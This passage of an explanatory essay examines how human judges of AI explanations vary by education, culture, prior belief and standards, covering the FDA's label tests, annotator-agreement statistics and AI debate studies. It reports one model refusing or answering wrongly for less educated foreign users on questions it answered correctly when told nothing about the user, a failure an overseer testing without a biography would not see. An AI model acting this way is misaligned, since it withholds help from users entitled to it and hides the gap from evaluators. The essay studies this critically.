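| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points when the user was both Iranian and less educated, and by four points or less otherwise. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, though with another set of biographies it fell to about 94% for less educated users from three countries. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, and it fell further for the educated American than for the less educated one, so a lack of schooling can't explain the drop.

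Some of Claude's failures were refusals. Across all the questions, it declined to answer about 11% of the time for less educated foreign users and 3.6% of the time when it was given no user biography. For example, it would not tell a Russian villager what type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, although it answered "nuclear" when it was told nothing about the user. It could evidently give the correct answer, and an overseer who tested it without a biography would have seen nothing wrong.

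The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues partly acknowledge. In one, Jimmy from small-town Texas says he "didn't get much schoolin'". Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot like that. All three models are also old now.

Later studies have used more natural cues or newer models, but they mostly measure something other than accuracy. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added a question, such as whether a symptom called for a doctor, to the end of real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. The answer should not have depended on who was asking, but two models' answers varied with the person's ethnicity, gender and age, in some subjects on more than half of the questions. These differences show that the answers were inconsistent, but not which groups got more wrong answers.

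*ConsistencyAI* (2025) is more reassuring. When 25 models answered the same questions for different fictional users, the answers had an average similarity of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But two very similar answers can still differ on an important fact.

A model's answers also depend on how it learns about the user. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two small models complete sentences from Wikipedia. When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often and their answers resembled the original text less. When the request was in African American English without mentioning race, they almost never refused, and their answers resembled the original slightly more than their answers to standard English requests did. Nonstandard English therefore doesn't always lead to worse answers.

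Fluency did matter in a larger experiment on writing tasks. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had an AI translate Chinese users' requests into English of varying quality and gave the results to 34 models. They rated each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and organization. An extra point on one of these raised the response's score by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale, so going from the worst to the best vocabulary would add less than half a point. Spelling and grammar mistakes in a request did not carry over much into the response. One of the qualities was how well the user's ideas were developed, so part of the effect may come from users asking for less, rather than from models giving worse responses to less fluent English.

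*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) does measure accuracy, but its users were small language models. Models that learned from a chatbot personalized to a user's history were 10.5% less accurate on average than models that learned from a standard one.

None of these studies establishes how accurately a current model answers people with little education. Developers could find out by having such people write the requests and then checking the answers. If judges only read explanations written in reply to a developer's own fluent requests, they may approve a system that gives less accurate answers to less educated users, who are the least able to notice the errors.

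### How drug regulators test weaker readers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription to test first whether the public, including weak readers, understands the label. Federal rules say the label must be understandable to ordinary people, "including individuals of low comprehension". *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, describes how to run the test.

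The company first lists the messages that matter most for safety, such as who must not take the drug. For each message, it sets a target for the share of people who must understand it, which should be higher when a mistake would be more dangerous. It then recruits a varied group that includes people with low literacy in proportion to their share of the American population. It uses a short reading test to identify people with low literacy, because the FDA does not consider education a reliable substitute.

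Participants keep the label in front of them and apply it to imagined cases. In one of the FDA's examples, John has diabetes and wants to take the drug, and participants say whether that is okay or not okay. Anyone could get this right half the time by guessing, so the interviewer also asks, "Why did you say that?" The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people pick it when they don't know. An interviewer can read the questions aloud so that people who understood the label don't fail because of how a question is worded. The reasons people give for wrong answers show the company which part of the label to rewrite before it tests again.

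The label passes only if the company can be reasonably confident that the true rate of understanding is above the target. Suppose the target is 85% and 360 of 400 people answer correctly. The observed rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%, so the label passes. If 90 of 100 people had answered correctly, the interval would be about 84% to 96%, and the label would fail.

This rule can still hide poor comprehension among low-literacy readers. Suppose 80 of the 400 people have low literacy and only 60 of them answer correctly, while 300 of the other 320 do. The total is still 360, so the label passes, although a quarter of the low-literacy readers misunderstood it. The guidance recommends that companies report results for this group separately and recruit enough of them for a useful analysis, but it doesn't set a separate pass mark for them. The label would have failed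 if it also had to reach 85% in that group.

The FDA also cautions that these studies do not predict behavior. Someone with diabetes can correctly say that John should not take the drug and then take it themselves. Companies often run a different kind of study to see how people use a product.

Researchers who study AI explanations rarely recruit this carefully. Baer and colleagues, for example, tested only people with at least a bachelor's degree. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Only one included people who reported impaired vision, although many explanations are charts or heat maps.

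Developers could adopt much of the FDA's method. They could give weaker readers an explanation of a melanoma and ask what a patient named John should do next, and why. Those readers would not need to know whether the diagnosis is right. The FDA likewise relies on clinical evidence to decide whether a drug is safe, and tests the label on the public only to find out whether people understand it.

The main obstacle is that an AI system writes a new explanation for each user, unlike a drug label, which is one fixed text, so developers could test only a sample of explanations. They would have to draw that sample from answers to questions worded the way weaker readers word them, and repeat the test whenever they change the model.

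## Culture, language and prior belief

A label test like the FDA's shows whether people in one country understand a text in one language. Two people who read equally well can disagree about an explanation because they grew up in different places or already hold a view on the subject. Culture can affect which kinds of causes a reader finds satisfying, what the words mean to that reader, and which number the reader picks on a rating form.

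### Which causes satisfy a reader

An AI system explaining why a nurse missed a dose could say that she was careless or that she had twelve patients that night. Both may be true, and readers may differ over which one explains the mistake.

In *Culture and Cause* (1994), Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found that American and Chinese students differed in how they explained social events but not physical ones. In reports of the same crimes, English-language newspapers put more weight on the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers put more on circumstances. When surveyed about recent murders, Chinese and American respondents also differed on whether a change in circumstances might have prevented them.

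The result for physical events suggests that American and Chinese patients may not differ much over what counts as a good reason for calling a mark a melanoma. Differences are more likely when an AI explains what a person did, or when readers think of the AI as a kind of person.

Many AI explanations encourage readers to attribute thoughts to the system. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) describe a tutoring program, Wiski, that tells students it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. They suggest telling students instead that the exercise matched most users at that level. People in cultures that emphasize roles and relationships might prefer the second explanation, but none of the 206 user studies that Peters and Carman reviewed had compared the two kinds.

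The two versions also make different claims, one about the program's estimate and the other about other students. If Wiski had never used data about other students, the version that mentions them would be unfaithful even if readers liked it. A developer can adapt an explanation to a culture by choosing which true causes to mention, but has to check each version separately for faithfulness.

### Words and examples in translation

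A translation can change a claim even when every word seems to have an obvious counterpart. The English "billion" is a thousand million and the German "Billion" is a million million, so a translator who keeps the word when translating into German makes the figure a thousand times too large. If "once" is left in English on a Spanish medicine label, a Spanish reader can take it to mean "eleven".

Examples can mislead even in a perfect translation. Common American advice on melanoma is to look for marks wider than a pencil eraser, which is about 6 millimeters. Someone who has only used block erasers would imagine something several times wider and might ignore a mark of 8 millimeters.

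Other words have a force that outsiders miss. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "presstitute", which is offensive in India but may not be detected by a toxicity filter built around American English.

A judge who reads only the English original cannot catch these problems. A bilingual judge can catch the wrong number but may overlook the eraser, because they already know its size from the original. A better check is to show people only the translation and ask how large a mark would have to be before they saw a doctor.

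### How people use rating scales

Two groups can hold the same opinions but give different ratings. Suppose both groups rate an explanation's accuracy from 1 to 5. People in one group choose 5 if they think it is accurate and 1 if they don't, while people in the other avoid extremes and choose 4 or 2.

| People in each group who think it is accurate | Mean rating, group that uses 1 and 5 | Mean rating, group that uses 2 and 4 |
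|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 of 100 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

If the pass mark is 4, the better explanation passes with one group and fails with the other. Adding 0.6 to all the cautious group's ratings would fix this, but it would also raise their rating of the worse explanation to 3.0, even further from the other group's 1.8.

Real differences between countries may be smaller than this. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that Japanese and Taiwanese teenagers chose the middle of a seven-point scale more often than Americans and Canadians did, and that Americans chose the extremes most. These differences were too small to change how the countries compared on the questions themselves.

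Some people also agree with almost any statement. Suppose 20 of 100 judges do this, while the other 80 split 48 to 32 in favor of the explanation. If the judges are shown "This explanation is accurate", 68 will agree. If they are shown "This explanation contains a mistake", 52 will agree. A developer who used only one of these statements would find that a majority agreed with it, whichever one it was. Showing every judge both statements would produce 120 agreements from 100 people, which would reveal that some had agreed with both.

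Such habits can look like differences in skill. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) asked 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities to rate news articles about South Africa from 1 ("definitely fake") to 5 ("definitely true"). Ten articles were real, and GPT-4o had written false versions of them. The South Africans did better than the other group on the real articles and worse on the fake ones. The study reports how far each group's ratings were from the ideal score, which was 5 for real articles and 1 for fake ones, so the average ratings can be calculated.

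| Readers | Real articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the fake articles slightly more believable than the real ones. The South Africans rated both kinds higher, and that alone would make them look better at recognizing real news and worse at spotting fakes. Schlippe and colleagues suggest that South Africans trust the news more, but the South African participants may just choose higher numbers. Local knowledge may have helped them a little, since they rated the fakes above the real articles by a smaller margin, but the groups are too small to be sure.

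Asking judges which of two explanations is better avoids much of this, because someone who never gives a 5 can still prefer one explanation to another. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate AI responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings. But people also differ in how often they call a tie. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found that people aged 18 to 34 called a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, and those 55 and over in 12.5%. Older people may be more cautious, or may see less difference between the responses.

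Developers who need ratings could have every judge first rate the same few explanations, some correct and some with planted errors. If one judge gives the correct ones a 4 and another gives them a 5, a later 4 from the first judge means something different from a 4 from the second.

### Whom researchers have tested

Most of the evidence about how people respond to AI explanations comes from Western countries. Peters and Carman's review covers 206 studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of these, 99 did not report where their participants came from, and the table covers the other 107.

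| Participants | Studies | Studies that generalized beyond the population they sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Only Western | 87 | 63 |
| Only non-Western | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 107 | 75 |

Studies with only Western participants generalized beyond their samples at least as often as studies with more diverse participants. For example, some included claims about what "users" or "humans" prefer based on tests of people in one country.

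Peters and Carman counted a study as generalizing if it made even one broad claim, even if it was more careful elsewhere. A broad claim may also be true. But 193 of the 206 papers and 28 of 34 literature reviews gave no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might affect their results.

More recent work is not necessarily more diverse. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which tested ways of showing people how factual a chatbot's answers are, recruited only Americans for all three of its studies, though it warns that the findings may not apply elsewhere. Some of the experiments described earlier have the same limit. Xuan and colleagues, for instance, tested people in Britain, and Recchia and colleagues hired freelancers in the United Kingdom.

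### What datasets show about groups of judges

Several datasets record each judge's background along with their verdicts. Most of these datasets cover what people find offensive, unsafe or likeable, and groups that disagree about those things may still agree about what is true.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 459 Americans read short passages and highlighted the answers to questions. Each answer scored between 0 and 1 depending on how closely it matched an answer key. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with a high-school education, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than the youngest group. Asian participants scored between 0.06 and 0.15 higher than White, Black and Hispanic participants. Pei and Jurgens suggest that unequal schooling and opportunity may explain the racial gaps, but they could not test this with their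 survey.

The scores also measure understanding imperfectly. Participants often found the right answer but highlighted too many words, which lowered their score. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 cases without a perfect score and found eight in which the participant was right and the answer key was wrong.

The South African news experiment also concerns factual accuracy, but with only 89 participants it says little about group differences.

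**Offense and safety.** Pei and Jurgens also asked 262 people how offensive they found a set of Reddit comments, and the differences between groups did not follow the same pattern as on the reading task. Education made no significant difference. Black participants found the comments more offensive than Asian participants did, while Hispanic participants found them less offensive, although both groups had scored below Asian participants on the reading task. A group's offensiveness ratings therefore could not have been used to predict its reading scores.

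Santy and colleagues asked 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries whether certain actions were socially acceptable and whether certain statements were hateful. GPT-4's answers on acceptability correlated at 0.74 with the average ratings from English-speaking countries, but at only 0.47 with those from Latin America. The correlation for a group of East Asian countries was also 0.74, so the divide was not simply between Western countries and the rest.

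The method also favors large groups. People from English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per action, and Latin Americans about one. An average of 28 opinions is much steadier than a single one, so it would correlate better with GPT-4's answers even if individuals in both groups agreed with GPT-4 equally often.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) analyzed verdicts from 104 Americans on the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. For 30% of the conversations, an expert chose "unsafe" but the majority chose "safe", and for 4% the reverse was true. One question on the form asked about misinformation, but the results for different groups combine it with questions about harm, bias, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any of them counted as "unsafe". The published comparisons therefore cannot show whether groups disagreed about facts, though other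 researchers could analyze the misinformation answers separately.

**Preference.** Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 AI models, often about their values or a controversial subject. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Participants were divided on whether an AI should reflect their own values. They mostly agreed that its answers should be factual, but they may still disagree about which answers are factual.

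Petrova and colleagues collected preferences from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. People chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have judged the models on different tasks.

All of Kirk and colleagues' participants spoke English. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) covers more languages, and 66% of its comparisons are not in English. *PLURAL* (2026), which includes data from India and Brazil, criticizes the earlier dataset for its narrow range of values and emphasis on Western countries. Like Kirk and colleagues' dataset, these newer ones record preferences. A similar dataset for factual explanations would need a reliable answer key as well as diverse judges.

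### Judges who already have an opinion

People who share a culture and a language can still disagree because their prior beliefs differ. Suppose one judge is 80% sure that a claim is true and another is only 20% sure. An AI then presents evidence that is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first judge should become 92% sure and the second 43% sure. The first will accept the claim and the second will reject it, although both have responded correctly to the evidence.

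In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Each judged whether specific claims were true, then took part in a debate or a consultancy and judged again. Each exchange lasted three rounds. GPT-4o played both debaters or the consultant, which defended the right answer only about half the time. The researchers checked the judges' answers against expert labels based on scientific papers.

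| Percentage of answers that were right, before and after | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2 → 71.1 | 62.0 → 69.0 |
| Consultancy | 63.4 → 55.9 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Consultancies where the AI opposed the judge's first answer | 65.5 → 52.6 | 59.8 → 65.4 |

The two groups began with similar accuracy, perhaps because a general belief about a topic is not enough to answer a specific question about it. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work could easily get that wrong.

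Skeptics improved with both methods. They finished 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, not a significant difference. Mainstream judges finished about 15 points higher after debate, a significant difference. A direct test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so these results do not establish that debate helps mainstream judges more.

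Mainstream judges did worst when a consultant argued against them. Rahman and colleagues' figures suggest that these judges were too easily persuaded, although the paper itself suggests that disagreement often makes judges resist. Mainstream judges switched to the right answer in 31 of the 40 sessions where the consultant correctly opposed a wrong one, but they also abandoned a right answer in 46 of the 76 where the consultant wrongly opposed it. They would have done better in these sessions by ignoring the consultant. Skeptics accepted correct opposition almost as often, in 31 of 43 sessions, but abandoned right answers in only 25 of 64.

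COVID-19 skeptics may not resemble people skeptical about other subjects, and 68 Americans are a small sample. Still, a developer who tested consultancy on only one group would have missed that it improved accuracy for skeptics and reduced it for mainstream judges.

### What a group average says about one judge

Critics can object that we can't learn much from this about any particular judge. Assuming that a person shares their group's average traits is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model to predict how individual people would label toxic comments. Giving the model each person's demographic background did not significantly improve its predictions.

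Rahman and colleagues' results give the objection some support. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the same exchanges, with and without a profile of the human judge that included age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. In consultancies, the profile raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human's verdict from 52.2% to 64.7%. In debates, agreement was 67.9% without the profile and 66.1% with it. Even with this fairly detailed profile, GPT-4o disagreed with the human judge about a third of the time.

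Cultural styles are also less uniform than they sound. Seeing oneself as closely bound to others and explaining events by their circumstances may both be more common in one country than another, but people who do one do not reliably do the other. Peters and Carman themselves warn that dividing the world into individualist and collectivist cultures risks stereotyping people.

Personality can matter too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people rated an AI's genuine answers as more accurate than its invented ones. The gap was 0.93 points among people with a low need for cognitive closure (the desire for definite answers) and 0.72 among those with a high need. A form that recorded only nationality and age would not capture this difference.

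But a difference too small to help predict one person's verdict can still matter for a large group. Suppose two groups' average ratings differ by 0.2 points, and ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks one person from each group, the person from the higher-rating group will give the higher rating only about 56% of the time. If the developer picks 100 people from each, the higher-rating group will have the higher average about 92% of the time.

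Training usually combines the verdicts of many judges, so a small difference between groups can affect the result. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting samples of 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. When the sample was all white, non-white participants were less satisfied with the choice than when the sample represented the whole population. The simulation used preferences, and nobody has shown an effect of the same size on judgments of accuracy.

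The objection is therefore a good reason not to guess an individual's verdict from their nationality, but it doesn't justify ignoring who is in the pool. Peters and Carman recommend recording nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and relevant attitudes separately, then testing which best predicts how people respond. For a claim about COVID-19, it would also make sense to ask judges what they believed before they read the explanation.

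## What disagreement between judges means

Judges can disagree even when they share a language, an education and an opinion on the subject. One doctor might mark the AI's explanation of the melanoma "accurate" while another marks it "inaccurate". A developer who sees only the marks cannot tell whether either doctor has made a mistake.

### Five causes and a test for each

| Cause | Example | Test | Result that points to this cause |
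|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | One doctor meant to click "accurate" and missed | Show the explanation again | The doctor gives the other answer and keeps to it |
| Missing knowledge | One doctor doesn't know that harmless moles tend to have an even pattern | Supply the fact | The doctor changes the verdict |
| An ambiguous item | "Dots near the edge" could mean just inside the mark or just outside it | Ask both doctors for their reasons, then reword the explanation | The reasons describe different things, and the doctors agree after the rewording |
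| A different standard | One doctor accepts an explanation that gets one feature out of two wrong, and the other doesn't | Reword the question, for example to "Is every feature present?" | The doctors agree on the narrower question |
| Inconsistency over time | One doctor has no settled view | Show the explanation several times, weeks apart | The verdict keeps changing |

These tests can mislead. A doctor who changes a verdict once may have slipped on either occasion, so telling a slip from inconsistency takes at least three showings of the same explanation. If the change follows a new fact, the doctor may have learned something or may just be yielding to pressure. A developer could check by giving other judges an irrelevant fact and counting how many change their verdicts too.

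Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put several of these causes into a formula for the label that judge *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t*:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here *μ* is the true label, *β* is error that comes from the item itself, such as ambiguous wording, *ρ* is the judge's stable tendency, and *σ* is noise from passing states such as tiredness. They give an example of a stable difference, in which a judge twice labels as true the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, while a judge with less medical knowledge twice labels it false. In their example of noise, a single judge says Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and later says it isn't.

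The formula shows that hiring more judges reduces errors that vary between judges, but not errors they all share. Suppose an explanation deserves a 3 out of 5 for accuracy, but its confident wording makes everyone rate it a point too high. If half the judges are also a point too harsh and the other half a point too lenient, those errors cancel in the average, and so does most of the noise. As the developer adds judges, the average still settles at 4 rather than 3.

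Chew and colleagues also give a version in which the true label can differ from judge to judge, and a way to check which version fits a set of labels better.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two judges who accept most explanations will often agree even if neither of them reads anything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p_o*, with the agreement that chance would produce, *p_e*:

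kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two judges read the same 100 explanations.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge A rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 80 of 100 explanations, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each judge accepts 70%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the explanations and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which means the judges reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

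Kappa also depends on how often the judges accept an explanation. If they both accepted 78 explanations, both rejected two and each accepted a different half of the other 20, they would still agree on 80. But chance agreement would be 0.79 and kappa only 0.05. A developer whose AI rarely makes mistakes can get a very low kappa from judges who agree four times out of five.

A high kappa can come from a shared error. If two judges accept every fluent explanation and reject every clumsy one, their kappa is 1, even if fluency has nothing to do with accuracy. The laypeople who judged 87% of GPT-3's less accurate medical answers valid must have agreed with one another most of the time. Inglis and Aberdein (2014) point out in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* that a consensus is spurious if everyone is wrong in the same way. They add that people can disagree about a question that has a definite answer.

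### From noise to information

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement between judges often carries information, though people who build datasets have long treated it as a sign of careless judges or vague instructions. They asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence reported that, with antibiotics in short supply during World War II, people used DDT to control the insects that spread typhus. Some readers thought it meant that antibiotics treat typhus, and others that they prevent it. When another sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". The split showed that the DDT sentence was vague, which a single judge's label would have hidden.

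Aroyo and Welty also warned that stricter instructions can raise agreement without improving the labels. In one example sentence, Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere "to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital. Under one dataset's guidelines, judges had to record that she was located in the capital. Judges who follow this rule will agree, even though one clear reading of the sentence is that she had left. A developer could similarly raise kappa by telling the two doctors to accept any explanation that names at least one real feature.

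In 2022 the language researcher Barbara Plank called legitimate disagreement "human label variation" to distinguish it from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI responses. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They conclude that developers should preserve label variation for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values.

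That conclusion is reasonable for preferences but applies poorly to facts. In a dataset about skin cancer, preserving the view that a particular melanoma is a harmless mole is useful only as a record of who makes that mistake.

Practice has changed less than theory. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and described a "consensus trap", in which developers still treat disagreement as technical noise.

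### Using judges' own reasons

A developer who wants to preserve label variation but not errors has to tell them apart. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this by asking judges to review their own reasons. Four judges read 500 pairs of sentences and said whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and said whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the judges who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

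In one pair of sentences, the first said that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two judges chose "neither" because the first sentence gives no upper limit, and both later stood by this. One judge chose "true" and another chose "false", but both later rejected their own reasons. Two of the other judges, however, accepted the reason for "false" that the judge who gave it had rejected.

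The table shows how agreement changed as the researchers removed labels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can be used with more than two judges.

| Labels kept | Agreement | Different labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose author still accepted the reason | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those whose reason at least two of the other three judges accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

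The rise to 0.69 is weak evidence of better labels, because removing whatever other judges reject will nearly always raise agreement. The rise to 0.50 is more informative. Judges did not stand by 221 of their own 1,933 reasons, and 38% of the pairs had at least one label that counted as an error. The researchers had picked pairs that earlier judges disagreed about, so errors may be rarer elsewhere. The judges had also just read one another's reasons, so some may have noticed a mistake while others gave way to the majority.

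Even so, a month later each pair still had an average of 1.5 labels that someone defended. These labels are the best candidates for real label variation.

Some of that variation comes from stable differences between the judges. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to identify which of the four judges wrote a label and its reason. It was right 57% of the time from a single example, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time when it averaged 50 examples. But the judges also differed in how much they wrote and how often they quoted the text, so the program's accuracy may reflect their writing habits as well as their standards.

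Judges may also be wrong about why they reached a verdict. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore inferred each judge's rules from the verdicts alone. A program listed the features present in each text, such as a mention of weapons, and looked for a simple rule that reproduced most of the judge's verdicts. When the researchers told one AI judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the program found the difference.

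They then applied it to the human verdicts on chatbot safety in the DICES dataset. Some people had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the question was only about the chatbot's reply. Those people had misunderstood the task and needed clearer instructions. Others had marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user said. The instructions did not cover that case, so the developers had to decide whether changing the subject was good enough. A majority vote would have treated both groups alike. The researchers tested the accuracy of the inferred rules mainly on AI judges, so the rules they found for people are less certain.

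### Psychiatrists who could not agree

Experts with similar training can also apply different standards. In Jafari, Rust and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three board-certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses by four AI models to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or ADHD. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing and discussing their differences. They then rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, using detailed descriptions of each score.

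The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 indicates poor agreement. The table shows five of the eight qualities.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
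| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about responses concerning ADHD. Their agreement on boundaries and disclaimers was worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203). One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this quality. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

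Interviews afterwards showed why the experts' scores differed. Expert C gave a high score only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, while Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed that a reply suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another.

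Jafari and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that better measurement could not remove this disagreement, because each expert was applying a coherent clinical philosophy. If the form had asked "Does the response say that it comes from an AI?", Experts A and C would probably have agreed almost every time. They would still have disagreed about whether a response needs to say so, but the developer would have known exactly what they disagreed about.

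The figure for boundaries is also low partly because a judge who gives nearly everything a 2 leaves little variation for the other judges' ratings to match. Each expert rated each response only once, so we don't know how consistently they would rate the same response. Inconsistency can't explain a pattern as regular as 163 out of 170, but it may explain some of the disagreement about correctness.

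### Mathematicians and a short proof

Judges can disagree even about whether a proof is valid, where personal standards should matter less than in judging a reply to someone in distress. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

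Inglis and colleagues then showed the people who had accepted the proof an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most did not change their verdict. The researchers infer that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity, because many of these people should have changed their verdict if they had simply overlooked the problem. Some may have been too stubborn to back down, but the difference between pure and applied mathematicians also suggests differing standards.

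In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. They strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid, but disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the two unusual arguments. A developer could easily collect this kind of knowledge by asking judges how many others they expect to agree with them.

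Mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof is valid may still agree that its theorem is true. Their disagreement may be about how much a proof can leave for the reader to fill in. A program such as Lean can check a version with every step written out, but that check doesn't determine how many of those steps a published proof should include.

### Judges who disagree with themselves

All these studies compare judges with one another, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used two existing datasets to compare judges with themselves. In Kirk and colleagues' dataset, some people had rated the same exchange more than once. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They decided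 that in 25 cases the exchange gave people no basis for an opinion, as with the greeting, and that in 14 others people could reasonably have judged the response in different ways. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps after seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

In the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests differed only in wording, the same person rated them more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

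The less consistent half of the judges were more lenient, rating requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

That doesn't mean the new verdicts were better, because there was no answer key and a judge can be consistently wrong. Part of the link with leniency could also be arithmetical, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing judges at random would reverse some close votes too. If five judges vote 3 to 2 for "harmless" and two of the three who voted "harmless" are removed, the verdict becomes "harmful", whatever the reason for removing them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent judges improves the resulting AI.

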